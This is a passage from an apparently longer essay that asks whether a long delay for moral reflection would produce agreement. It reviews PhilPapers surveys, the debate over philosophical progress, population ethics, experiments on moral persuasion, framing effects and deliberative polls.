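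A defender of delay could reply that the reflection happens among the young. People under 30 seem to change their minds more on some questions, and they can weigh arguments that their grandparents never heard. But children also absorb the views of their parents, teachers and friends without much thought, and a survey of adults can't show whether they reflected on their views or absorbed them. A government could use a long delay to teach every child to despise a minority, and the data would show the same pattern, with each generation settled in its views and the average moving steadily in one direction.

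Active updating isn't always reflection either, because Kiley and Vaisey count any lasting change as updating, whatever caused it. On gay rights, some people may have followed the politicians they already supported. Others may have reconsidered because of someone they knew. Rosenfeld notes that the number of Americans with an openly gay friend or relative rose rapidly in the 1980s and 1990s. Getting to know the people a moral rule affects is a much better reason to revise it than hearing that a party leader has done so, but both would raise φ in the same way.

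## How much philosophers change their minds and agree

Most people have little time to examine their moral views, so the public's views may change slowly only because few people examine them. Professional philosophers do this as their job, and spend decades reading arguments, including their opponents', and looking for flaws in their own. If ten years of reflection tended to bring people closer to agreement, we would expect to see some sign of it among philosophers.

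Philosophers are an imperfect stand-in for a society reflecting on moral questions. They may get more credit for disagreeing with a colleague than for confirming her findings, which would keep disputes going. But most of those surveyed share a language, an education and a style of argument, so they should find it easier to agree than humanity as a whole would.

### Two surveys of professional philosophers

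The best evidence comes from two surveys run through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. In *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2013) reported how 931 philosophers answered 30 multiple-choice questions in 2009. They had invited the staff of 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, and about 47% replied. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, they kept those questions, added 70 more, and invited 7,685 philosophers from a much wider range of departments. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

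With response rates this low, the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. In the 2020 sample, specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and related fields were overrepresented by about half, and women were underrepresented by about a quarter. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers to correct for both, and few results moved by more than three points. They could not correct for differences they had no data on, such as a dislike of answering philosophical questions by multiple choice.

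The table gives the uncorrected answers for 2020. Some rows add up to more than 100% because people could choose several answers.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which approach to ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 18% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes (realism) 62%, no (anti-realism) 26%, other 12% |
| What makes a life go well? | Objective list 53%, satisfied desires 19%, good experiences 13%, other 20% |
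| May we eat animals and animal products? | Both 48%, only animal products 26%, neither 18%, other 10% |
| Is the death penalty permissible? | No 75%, yes 18%, other 7% |
| Is abortion permissible in the first three months? | Yes 82%, no 13%, other 5% |
| Does philosophy make progress? | A little 47%, a lot 42%, none 4%, other 8% |

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists think some acts are wrong even when their results are good, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. On an objective-list theory, things like friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them.

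Philosophers agree much more about abortion and the death penalty than about the theories meant to settle such questions. They also differ from the American public on the death penalty, which about half of Americans find morally acceptable. Reflection may explain that difference, but so may politics, since 53% of the philosophers surveyed favoured socialism and 30% capitalism. We can't tell which without knowing what they thought before they became philosophers.

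Comparing specialists with other philosophers raises the same problem. In the leading departments, 41% of applied ethicists thought people should give up all animal products, compared with 21% of philosophers in general. Studying the arguments may have persuaded them, or people who already cared about animals may have chosen to study ethics. Self-selection can be strong, as in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Specialists in moral theory were still divided among the same three approaches as other philosophers.

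### What changed in eleven years

The 2020 sample was too different from the first for a direct comparison, so Bourget and Chalmers selected 100 departments similar to the original 99. In those 100 departments, 648 of 2,407 philosophers (27%) had completed the new survey. They also compared the answers of people who took both surveys.

They measured change by the "swing" towards a view. On a question with two answers, this is half the change in the gap between them, so a view whose lead grows from 60–40 to 65–35 has a swing of 5 points. Among the people who answered twice, most swings over the eleven years were under 2 points and the largest was 5.9. The table shows the swings on moral questions.

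| View | Swing among the same people | Swing in comparable departments |
|---|---|---|
| One should divert the trolley to save five people | −5.9 | −3.1 |
| Virtue ethics | +4.4 | +1.9 |
| Moral judgments don't state facts (non-cognitivism) | +4.2 | +1.5 |
| Consequentialism | −4.0 | −0.5 |
| Moral realism | +2.2 | +2.7 |
| Deontology | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| People can judge an act wrong and feel no motive to avoid it (externalism) | 0 | +4.4 |

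Among philosophers who answered both surveys, four of the ten largest swings were on moral questions, so their moral views seem no more fixed than their other views. But the largest swing, a rise in opposition to diverting a trolley, may be due to the order of the questions. The 2020 survey added a question about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. Among respondents who took a side on diverting the trolley, 22.5% of those who saw the footbridge question first were against it, compared with 10.8% of those who saw it second. If half the respondents saw the footbridge question first, this would have raised opposition by about 6 points, almost exactly the rise among philosophers who answered both surveys.

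Like Downey's figures for the public, these are net changes, so they don't show how many philosophers switched. With only two surveys, we also can't separate lasting changes of mind from passing ones, which Kiley and Vaisey could do with three interviews. Still, the surveys give little evidence that reflecting for a living makes people change their views quickly.

Staff turnover explains some of what did change, just as newcomers account for part of the movement in the general public. The departments moved 4.4 points towards externalism about moral motivation, but the people who answered twice did not move at all. When Bourget and Chalmers removed those people from the departments' figures, the views that did better in the departments than among individuals were often the ones that younger philosophers favour. On consequentialism, newcomers seem to have limited the change by making up for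 most of the support it lost among older philosophers.

None of this brought philosophers much closer to agreement. Among those in the comparable departments who chose exactly one of the three approaches to ethics, the chance that two people picked at random had chosen the same one was 34.0% in 2009 and 33.6% in 2020. With three approaches, that chance can't fall below 33.3%, so philosophers were about as divided as they could be both times. Agreement on moral realism grew slightly, with support among those who took a side rising from 67% to 70%. At that pace, support would take about another century to reach 95%, and a rise this small could easily be chance.

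There seems to have been no third survey, since PhilPapers' *2009 and 2020 articles* covers only the surveys from those two years. Philosophers' impressions of what their colleagues think are a poor substitute for a survey. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers in 2009 to guess how their colleagues had answered, the guesses were quite inaccurate.

### The dispute over philosophical progress

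Eleven years is a short time in a subject more than two thousand years old. Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophy has made progress over longer periods, but that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions far less than scientists have about theirs.

Chalmers compares mathematics and philosophy on the questions that people considered big at the start of a period. A list of today's big questions would always show disagreement, because people stop thinking of a question as big once everyone agrees on the answer. By his count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 open problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900, and partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

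Chalmers suggests that, on an optimistic view, perhaps 10–20% more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 held true beliefs about the big questions of 1809. This guess works out to only 0.5–1 percentage points per decade.

Chalmers explains the slow pace by how easily philosophers can reject one another's premises. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy person for his organs. Nearly all philosophers accept that this case refutes the simplest form of utilitarianism, the view that we should always do whatever produces the most wellbeing. But utilitarians can reply that people do more good in the long run by following firm rules against killing. They have then replaced a crude version of their theory with a better one. Chalmers thinks arguments usually lead to this kind of "sophisticated disagreement".

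In *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, Dietrich (2011) denies that philosophy has made any progress. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university, where he faints in the physics and biology lectures but easily follows the philosophy classes and corrects the professor. Dietrich accepts that society has learned that slavery is wrong, but he argues that activists and politicians brought this about while philosophers had to catch up, and that philosophers still can't agree on why slavery is wrong.

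Dietrich overstates his case. He makes exceptions for Locke on individual liberty and Mill on women's rights, and he could have added Beccaria on the death penalty. He also says that philosophers did not start the animal rights movement. Compassion in World Farming was founded eight years before Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), but the book inspired many of the people who joined the movement. His point about slavery also matters less for a delay than he thinks. A government can ban slavery without knowing which theory best explains why it is wrong. It would need a theory mainly for unfamiliar cases, where people have no firm judgments.

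Daniel Stoljar is more hopeful. He argues in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* that philosophers keep returning to the same topics but not to the same questions. Descartes argued that the mind can't be physical because matter is nothing but extension in space, and thought is not a kind of extension. Philosophers and scientists later abandoned that idea of matter, and his argument with it. Hume argued that it is never rational to infer the future from the past, because the conclusion doesn't follow logically from the evidence. Most philosophers now think that good evidence can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Stoljar counts both problems as solved. People still argue about consciousness and induction, but he thinks they are arguing about successor problems, which appear in every field. For example, a historian who explains the Second World War by the First can then ask what caused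 the First.

Chalmers and Stoljar disagree less than it seems, because Stoljar counts answers to precisely stated questions and Chalmers counts agreement on broad ones. Slezak's *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, a reply to Stoljar with the same title, objects that some disputes about the mind have hardly changed since the seventeenth century. A bigger difficulty for a delay is how long such progress takes. Stoljar credits twentieth-century writers with spotting the assumption behind Hume's problem, about two hundred years after Hume stated it. His two main examples also come from outside ethics.

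Another common defence of philosophy is that its solved problems leave the subject. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics all grew out of philosophy once people found reliable ways to answer their questions, so the questions that remain are bound to look unsolved. Chalmers thinks this is partly right. But the new sciences often left the original question unanswered. Psychologists, for example, have learned a great deal about the mind without settling how it relates to the body.

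Settled questions in ethics tend to become common sense instead of a new science. Nobody would include slavery in a survey of live disputes, so the PhilPapers figures understate how much philosophers agree about morality. However, Chalmers suggests that when philosophers came to agree on questions such as whether all people are equal, their views were changing along with the rest of society's. If so, this agreement is not evidence that professional reflection leads philosophers to agree.

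Philosophers could also have moved closer to the truth without knowing it. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress*, distinguish making progress from being able to tell that one has made it. This possibility is somewhat reassuring for philosophers, but less so for a government that has to act when a delay ends and can't tell which of several expert camps is right.

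### Population ethics from 1984 to 2021

Population ethics is a good test case because it is young, technical and full of able people. It is the study of how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people, which anyone deciding whether to fill other galaxies would need to know. Parfit gave the field its central problem, the Repugnant Conclusion, in 1984. In the wording that *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) discusses, this is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things equal, even though its members have lives "barely worth living".

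It follows at once if the best future is the one with the largest total of wellbeing. Ten billion people at a level of 100 have the same total as a trillion people at a level of 1, so slightly more than a trillion would be better. The obvious response is to give up adding. But Parfit found that a few mild assumptions lead to much the same place:

1. Start with ten billion people at level 100.
2. Raise them all to 101 and add ten billion others at level 10, whose lives are worth living. This seems better, since everyone who already existed gains and the newcomers have lives worth having.
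3. Now put all twenty billion at level 60. This also seems better, because the average was only 55.5 and everyone is now equal.
4. If each step is an improvement, twenty billion people at 60 are better than ten billion at 100. Ten rounds in the same proportions end with about ten trillion people at a level of 0.6.

We can avoid the conclusion only by rejecting one of the steps or denying that a series of improvements makes things better overall. In 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng turned reasoning of this kind into a formal impossibility result. From 2000 on, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several stronger theorems. They show that no theory can satisfy every condition on certain short lists, although each condition looks hard to give up.

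These proofs compel agreement in a way that Chalmers finds most philosophical arguments don't, because nobody can reasonably deny them. But they only show that the conditions conflict, so people can choose which one to drop. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Others think that adding people with mediocre lives can make the world worse, that some populations can't be precisely compared, or that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Parfit was still looking for a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion shortly before he died in 2017.

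In 2021, 37 years after Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* presented the Repugnant Conclusion, 29 philosophers, economists and others published a joint statement about it. They agreed that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the main goal of research in the field.

The 29 did not agree on whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true. Some thought it was. Others weren't sure but thought it would be no great problem if it were true, or treated it as one consideration among many, and some doubted that the question made sense. They did not endorse a theory of population ethics, and said they didn't know whether the correct one would imply the conclusion.

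Even this limited agreement came from people who chose to sign, so it doesn't show what the whole field thinks. Ng, Ord and MacAskill signed Zuber and colleagues' statement, but Arrhenius did not. Critics complained that the statement contained no new arguments. That complaint may be unfair, since it was partly meant to get people to take the existing arguments more seriously, but this aim suggests that the signatories were partly trying to change the field's habits.

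### Whether more philosophers or more time would help

Parfit thought non-religious ethics was too young to judge, and population ethics is younger still. A much larger profession might therefore do in ten years what would otherwise take a century. This is most plausible for work that people can divide up, such as proving theorems, finding counterexamples and checking which principles are compatible.

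It is less plausible that adding philosophers would speed up agreement. According to LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), which announces a paper by the philosopher Lewis Ross, philosophers already divide big questions into ever smaller ones and publish thousands of papers on them, yet they are notoriously reluctant to take each other's conclusions on trust. Mathematicians can use a colleague's theorem without proving it again, but philosophers usually want to work through a moral argument themselves. Ten times as many philosophers could write ten times as many papers, but each philosopher would still read at the same speed.

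Unlike adding people, allowing more time means that some philosophers retire and are replaced. If philosophers hold their posts for forty years, a quarter of them leave in ten years and three-quarters in thirty. Suppose newcomers are 10 percentage points more likely to hold some view than the people they replace. Support then rises by 2.5 points in a ten-year delay and 7.5 in a thirty-year one. Philosophers are replaced faster than the adult population, but replacement brings agreement only if each new generation leans towards the majority view.

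New methods might do more than either. Chalmers notes that philosophers have adopted many in the past century, including formal logic and experiments on people's intuitions, and still disagree about the big questions. Colin McGinn is more pessimistic, and thinks the problems have answers that human minds can't reach. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Philosophy's Inertia*, he compares us to dogs, which understand only a little of what goes on around them. If McGinn is right, a century of delay would be no better than a decade. Chalmers thinks the question is open and that philosophers should carry on as if they can find the answers.

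Philosophers have clearly made progress in working out what the options are. Before 1984, a government could have adopted a population policy without noticing that its principles contradicted one another. Its advisers can now list the main theories and say which attractive principle each one gives up. This is one of the kinds of clarification that matter for a delay, because views can become better reasoned without becoming more alike. It would be most useful to decision-makers who had not yet committed themselves, since they could avoid positions that nobody can consistently hold. They would still have to choose among the remaining positions, and after 37 years the experts could not tell them which to pick.

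## Whether argument and reflection change individual moral views

Surveys of philosophers can't show whether an argument changed anyone's mind, because people may choose to study a subject on which they already hold a view. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning some people to encounter the argument and comparing them with people who don't. Most of these experiments present a few minutes or an hour of argument, far less than a philosopher encounters in a career.

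### University classes on eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, followed 730 students on three philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. The students read a ten-page article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They then spent a 50-minute class on it, and about half began that class by watching an 11-minute film that included footage from such farms. They answered anonymous questionnaires about five weeks before the class and a few days after it. The researchers also had campus restaurant receipts, running until about ten weeks after the class, for 113 of these students and 226 others who weren't taking the courses.

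| Group | Thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical | Purchases that included meat |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and discussion | 37% before, 56% after | 29.8% before, 25.1% after |
| Reading, film and discussion | 35% before, 51% after | 29.6% before, 20.9% after |
| No instruction | Not asked | 30.7% before, 30.4% after |

Among students who answered both questionnaires, agreement rose 17 points, from 37% to 54%. At three points per decade, the typical pace in James Davis's survey data, American opinion would take more than fifty years to move that far.

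Every student on the three courses took the class, so the questionnaires had no comparison group, and some students may have written what they thought a philosophy professor wanted to read. An earlier experiment by the same researchers did have a comparison group. They divided 1,143 students between a class on meat and a class on charity, and afterwards 43% of the meat group thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Meat fell from 28% to 25% of the meat group's purchases and didn't fall in the charity group.

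Students' opinions were only loosely connected to their purchases. In the later study, 20% of purchases by students who called factory-farmed meat unethical contained meat, compared with 26% of purchases by other students. The film added nothing to the change in opinion but may have added to the change in purchases. Without the film, the fall in meat purchases was only just statistically significant, and it was based on the receipts of 57 students. The evidence that argument alone changes behaviour is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changes opinions. A lifetime of argument may not change behaviour much more, since earlier research summarised by Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that professional ethicists behaved no better than other professors on measures ranging from charitable donations to answering students' emails.

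The researchers chose meat-eating as the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that people should eat less meat, so any effect would probably go in one direction. They assigned no reading in defence of eating meat, though the teaching assistants raised objections in class. So the experiment shows that students will move towards a conclusion when they read a good case for it, but not where they would have ended up after reading the best case on each side.

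The evidence on how long such effects last is mixed. At Occidental College in California, economics students heard about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. But Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, describe a follow-up by the Occidental team in which a reduction of 5.6 percentage points lasted three years. Their own two experiments, at British universities, covered only one meal each. In the first, 73% of those who watched a video about farming and the environment chose a meal without meat, against 29% of those who watched one about renewable energy. The effect was huge, but the comparison included only 39 people. In the second, with 102 students, about 20% of those who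 saw a video on the environment or on ethics chose the vegan dinner, and nobody in the control group did.

Results like these look less impressive beside the rest of the field. Green, Smith and Mathur (2024) reviewed the most rigorous randomised trials in *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* and concluded that no persuasive message could yet be called "well-validated". Figures in Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn't Easy* imply an average effect below 0.1 standard deviations for attempts to reduce consumption of all animal products. Jan (2025), who reviewed the analysis for The Unjournal in *Evaluation 2*, objects that it left out small studies unnecessarily and relied on guesswork in coding effects, so the average may be off. Even so, a class that moves stated opinion by 17 points can't be assumed to change diets much.

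### Arguments for giving to charity

*Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four online experiments comparing how arguments and stories affect donations. Some people read a philosophical argument for donating, some read the story of a child whom donations had helped, and some read both. A control group read something neutral, such as a passage from a school physics textbook. Schwitzgebel recalls in Nautilus that the stories raised donations above the control level but the arguments never did.

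Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman wondered whether earlier arguments for charitable giving had been badly written, so they invited other people to submit better ones and planned to test the 20 most promising. One raised donations. When 20 arguments are tested, there is a fair chance that one will appear to work by luck, so a result like this needs repeating. Schwitzgebel has since become more confident. In October 2025, he and Kirstan Brodie presented *Philosophical Arguments Can Boost Charitable Giving*, as Bauer (2025) announced on the Experimental Philosophy Blog. But Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025) still called the evidence on rational appeals inconclusive in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*. The evidence suggests that some arguments work, most do little, and nobody can reliably predict which ones will work.

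Whether an argument works also depends on who hears it. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments for positions on nine moral issues. Arguments about care and fairness could persuade people of any politics, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity could persuade conservatives. Moral argument theory relies on this difference between individuals to explain why public opinion drifts in a liberal direction.

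### Conversations on the doorstep

Outside universities, the best evidence of lasting change comes from deep canvassing, door-to-door campaigning in which the canvasser mostly listens. Broockman compares it to therapy in Scientific American. The canvasser gets voters to recall a time when they suffered discrimination, then helps them connect it with what transgender people experience.

Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested whether a conversation could reduce prejudice against transgender people. They studied 501 voters in Miami, where the county had recently passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Some voters had a conversation of about ten minutes on the subject, and the others had one about recycling. The first group became less prejudiced, and the difference was still there three months later. "We don't have data beyond three months,"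 Broockman told Inverse, in *Talking to Bigots Temporarily Cures Bigotry*. Blue State, a campaign agency, notes that the change was larger than the average warming of Americans towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012.

The pair later ran three more field experiments with 230 canvassers. In the first, on immigration, conversations that relied on arguments alone had no detectable effect. Otherwise identical conversations that also included an exchange of personal stories shifted attitudes for at least four months, though by only 0.08 standard deviations. That fits the early charity experiments and counts against the view that reasoning would produce most of the moral progress during a delay. However, recalling your own mistreatment and applying it to someone else is arguably a kind of moral reasoning, and perhaps a better kind than following a syllogism.

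The effect doesn't always last. *Can deep canvassing promote anti-carceral attitudes*, an experiment on jail policy, found that support for reducing the use of jail was higher one week after the conversations. Much of the effect disappeared after people encountered an opposing message, or after six months. During a long delay, everyone would encounter opposing messages many times.

The value of a class that changes moral views depends heavily on how much of the change lasts. If a class moves opinion by 17 points and half of the remaining gain disappears every three months, about one point is left after a year. If half of the gain were permanent instead, 8.5 points would be left, which is more than opinion typically moves in two decades in Davis's data. A questionnaire given a few days after the class can't distinguish these cases. If Kiley and Vaisey are right that people mostly return to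 settled dispositions, it is safer to guess that the gain fades almost completely.

These experiments also use familiar questions. Most of the Riverside students had probably already heard arguments for vegetarianism. People asked who should own a distant galaxy would have no settled view to return to, so they might be easier to persuade, but the next speaker might also find it easier to change their minds back.

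### Asking philosophers to reflect first

People may change their minds for the worse, and none of the experiments so far could detect that. One partial test, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, is whether people who reflect more are less swayed by the wording of a question or the order in which they see two cases. Neither should affect what is right, so reflection should reduce their influence if it improves moral judgement.

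Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether wording changes moral judgments among 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers preferred the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% when they were described by how many would die. The wording must therefore have determined the answer for at least 47% of them. The gap was 40 points among the non-philosophers, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

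The order of the scenarios also affected participants' judgments. Participants rated diverting a runaway boxcar, so that it kills one person instead of five, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). They gave it 3.2 on average if they saw it first, but 4.2 if they had just read about killing someone by pushing or dropping him into the boxcar's path. The order affected philosophers no less than other participants.

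Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to think of arguments on both sides and to imagine how they would respond if someone described the case differently. This group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and typically spent about twice as long on each trolley case as the others did. The extra reflection didn't reduce the effect of either order or wording. Neither did expertise in the problems or having held a stable opinion on them beforehand. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases alike when they saw them in one order, and 56% did in the other. This difference was larger than among other philosophers, but not significantly so.

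A minute or two of extra thought is a very weak dose of reflection, and we can't infer from it what ten years would do. The results for specialists are more worrying, because they had already spent years reflecting. Other results are more encouraging. In 2012 the same researchers had found that the order of the cases also shifted philosophers' support for a general principle, that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. This time it didn't, so principles may be steadier than verdicts on cases. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five kinds of framing in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, and found one that affected laypeople but had no detectable effect on moral philosophers, which was whether a question about diverting a shark mentioned the five swimmers saved or the fisherman killed. Wiegmann concedes that this result wouldn't survive a correction for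 the number of tests. Across all five framings, the philosophers' advantage wasn't significant.

Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, argues that people misread framing effects, because our intuitions are perfectly stable but contradict one another. He feels at the same time that the safe programme is right under one description, that the gamble is right under the other, and that the description can't matter. If he is right, reflection can help people notice the contradiction, but noticing it doesn't show them which intuition to give up. The order effects suggest that people often adjust their judgment of the second case to fit what they said about the first. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated thinkers likewise seldom agreed unless they met the cases in the same order. People can therefore become more consistent while their conclusions still depend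 on which case they happened to meet first.

### Kornblith's case against reflection

In *On Reflection* (2012), the philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues more generally that philosophers greatly overrate reflection as a way of reaching the truth. Ambardekar's *On the Epistemic Value of Reflection* distinguishes two arguments in Kornblith's work. The first is that checking a belief requires knowing why you hold it, and people often don't. In a 1977 experiment, shoppers chose the stockings at the right-hand end of a display four times as often as those at the left, but when asked why, they cited the knit and the workmanship. Someone who reflects this way examines reasons that had nothing to do with her choice, and probably finds them satisfactory. The second argument is that reflection is worth little unless it changes our minds for the better, and Kornblith doubts that it does.

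Ambardekar has a good answer to the first. A juror can ask whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict without asking where her own hunch came from, and a student can ask whether the taste of meat justifies an animal's suffering without knowing why she likes bacon. Her biases may still affect her answer. Some of the psychological evidence is also weaker than it once seemed. Critics of reflection have cited experiments in which pictures of watching eyes changed how people behaved, and Knobe points out that research on subtle cues of this general kind has had spectacular failures of replication, although the framing results have held up.

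Other philosophers defend reflection for different reasons, for example that it makes people responsible for what they believe. That may be true, but the case for a delay depends on reflection leading to better decisions.

Ambardekar accepts that reflection has to change minds for the better, and doesn't insist that solitary reflection does, but replies that Kornblith's evidence is about people thinking alone. When two people disagree and have to give each other reasons, each may hear objections that neither would have thought of alone. This doesn't prove that reflecting together is reliable, and Ambardekar doesn't claim it does.

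The Riverside classes involved this kind of social reflection, and they also show one of its risks. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39% pledged, but the share ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another, even though the groups had the same reading. One teaching assistant reported that after a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, others seemed more willing to do the same.

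## What happens when citizens deliberate

In the Riverside classes, one student's public pledge to avoid meat seems to have swayed others. Political scientists have tried to organise discussions without this kind of pressure, in which people hear both sides and never have to announce their decisions. The best-known format is the deliberative poll, which the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin developed. It is closer than a philosophy class to what defenders of delay have in mind, because a cross-section of the public discusses questions on which the public disagrees.

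### A weekend in Dallas

The organisers of a deliberative poll first survey a random sample of citizens. They then send them the best arguments for and against each proposal, in a briefing that people of different political views have checked for balance. The participants usually meet for a long weekend and talk in small, randomly assigned groups. A moderator takes each group through the arguments on both sides without revealing an opinion. The group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Nobody takes a vote or tries to reach a consensus. At the end, each participant privately fills in the same questionnaire as before. A control group answers the questionnaire both times but skips everything in between.

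*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of an experiment called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a weekend at a hotel in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Another 844 voters served as the control group. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classed 26 of these as extremely polarised, meaning that most Democrats and most Republicans with a view took opposite sides, and at least 15% of each party chose the most extreme answer on its side.

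Some of the shifts on these 26 proposals were enormous.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
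| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

These are among the most dramatic cases, but the parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 they did so significantly more than in the control group. Democrats' feelings towards Republicans also warmed by 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats by 14.

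The parties sometimes moved closer without meeting in the middle. Democrats already opposed reducing refugee admissions and became more opposed, so the gap narrowed only because Republicans shifted more in the same direction. On the 21 less polarised proposals, the parties moved significantly closer on just five. This suggests that discussion narrows disagreement mainly where people have taken their party's side without hearing much from the other. If so, the results are weaker evidence about disagreements that remain when people already know the arguments, as philosophers do.

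### What was left a year later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend and during a bitter presidential campaign. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). They report that the participants' average was 4.14 before the weekend, 3.87 at the end of it and 4.05 ten months later. About a third of the change remained, and even that seemed to disappear when the researchers accounted for changes in the control group.

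People moved left on immigration and right on the economy, so these larger shifts partly cancelled out in the average. On immigration, the score fell from 4.34 to 3.17 and then rose back to 4.01. Health care was the only issue on which nearly all of the change lasted, and that change was small (from 4.03 to 3.79, then 3.81).

The effects on voting look much more durable. In October 2020, 59.5% of the participants planned to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. Participants were also following the campaign more closely, had more confidence in their own political opinions and more often knew which party controlled each house of Congress. Fishkin and colleagues call this a civic awakening. They think the weekend made people more engaged citizens, who then relied more on their own policy views when choosing a candidate.

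The 15-point effect on votes is odd, though, because the weekend's effect on policy views had almost disappeared. The only path to a Biden vote that the researchers could trace before the election was the change in people's policy views during the weekend. That change raised the chance of a Biden vote by about two percentage points overall, and by six among people with middling views. The groups also differed from the start, because the share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 points higher in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for education, party and earlier opinions of both candidates, participants with middling views still favoured Biden more than expected, so some of the effect is probably real, but 15 points seems too high.

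Fishkin and colleagues don't think the return to old policy views undermines the method. A deliberative poll is meant to find out what the public would think if it had considered a question properly, and a government can act on the answer before memories fade. That is a fair defence of using deliberative polls for advice, but the return to old views makes it less likely that people who deliberate early in a ten-year delay will still hold their considered views at the end of it. On this evidence, a government that wants considered judgments should ask for them just before it decides.

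Opinions lasted better after a second event, though the follow-up came sooner. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room* describes the event, in which another national sample met online in June 2023 to discuss elections and democratic reform. The lab's *America in One Room: Democratic Reform* reports the results of a survey three months later.

| View | Before | End of event | Three months later | Share of change kept |
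|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions on release | 50% | 65% | 58% | About half |
| Don't let party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49% | 72% | 59% | Under half |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | Over half |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | All |

The lab's summary covers only proposals on which the lasting change was statistically significant, so participants probably kept less of their initial change in opinion on a typical proposal. People may also hold on to new views about voting procedures more easily than new views about immigration, because campaigns attack them less often. Gains in confidence lasted better than changes in policy views, as in the 2019 experiment. The share of participants who thought their political opinions were worth listening to rose from 65%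 to 75% and was still 74% three months later.

Two other events fit this pattern loosely. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes an online poll on climate and energy in 2021, with 962 participants and a control group of 661. Opinion shifted on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. A year later, participants who considered climate important were more likely than similar people in the control group to want a Democratic Congress, and those who considered it unimportant were less likely to. Deliberation seems to have tied people's votes more closely to their priorities.

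The Youth Vote event in July 2024 brought together 430 first-time voters, according to the Close Up Foundation (2024), one of the hosts. Siu surveyed them again before and after that year's election for *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*. Her conference abstract mentions "some persistent opinion changes" and more confidence in discussing policy, but doesn't give the size of the changes. Young adults seem to update more than older adults on some questions, so exact figures for this group would be especially useful.

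### Do people agree more after talking?

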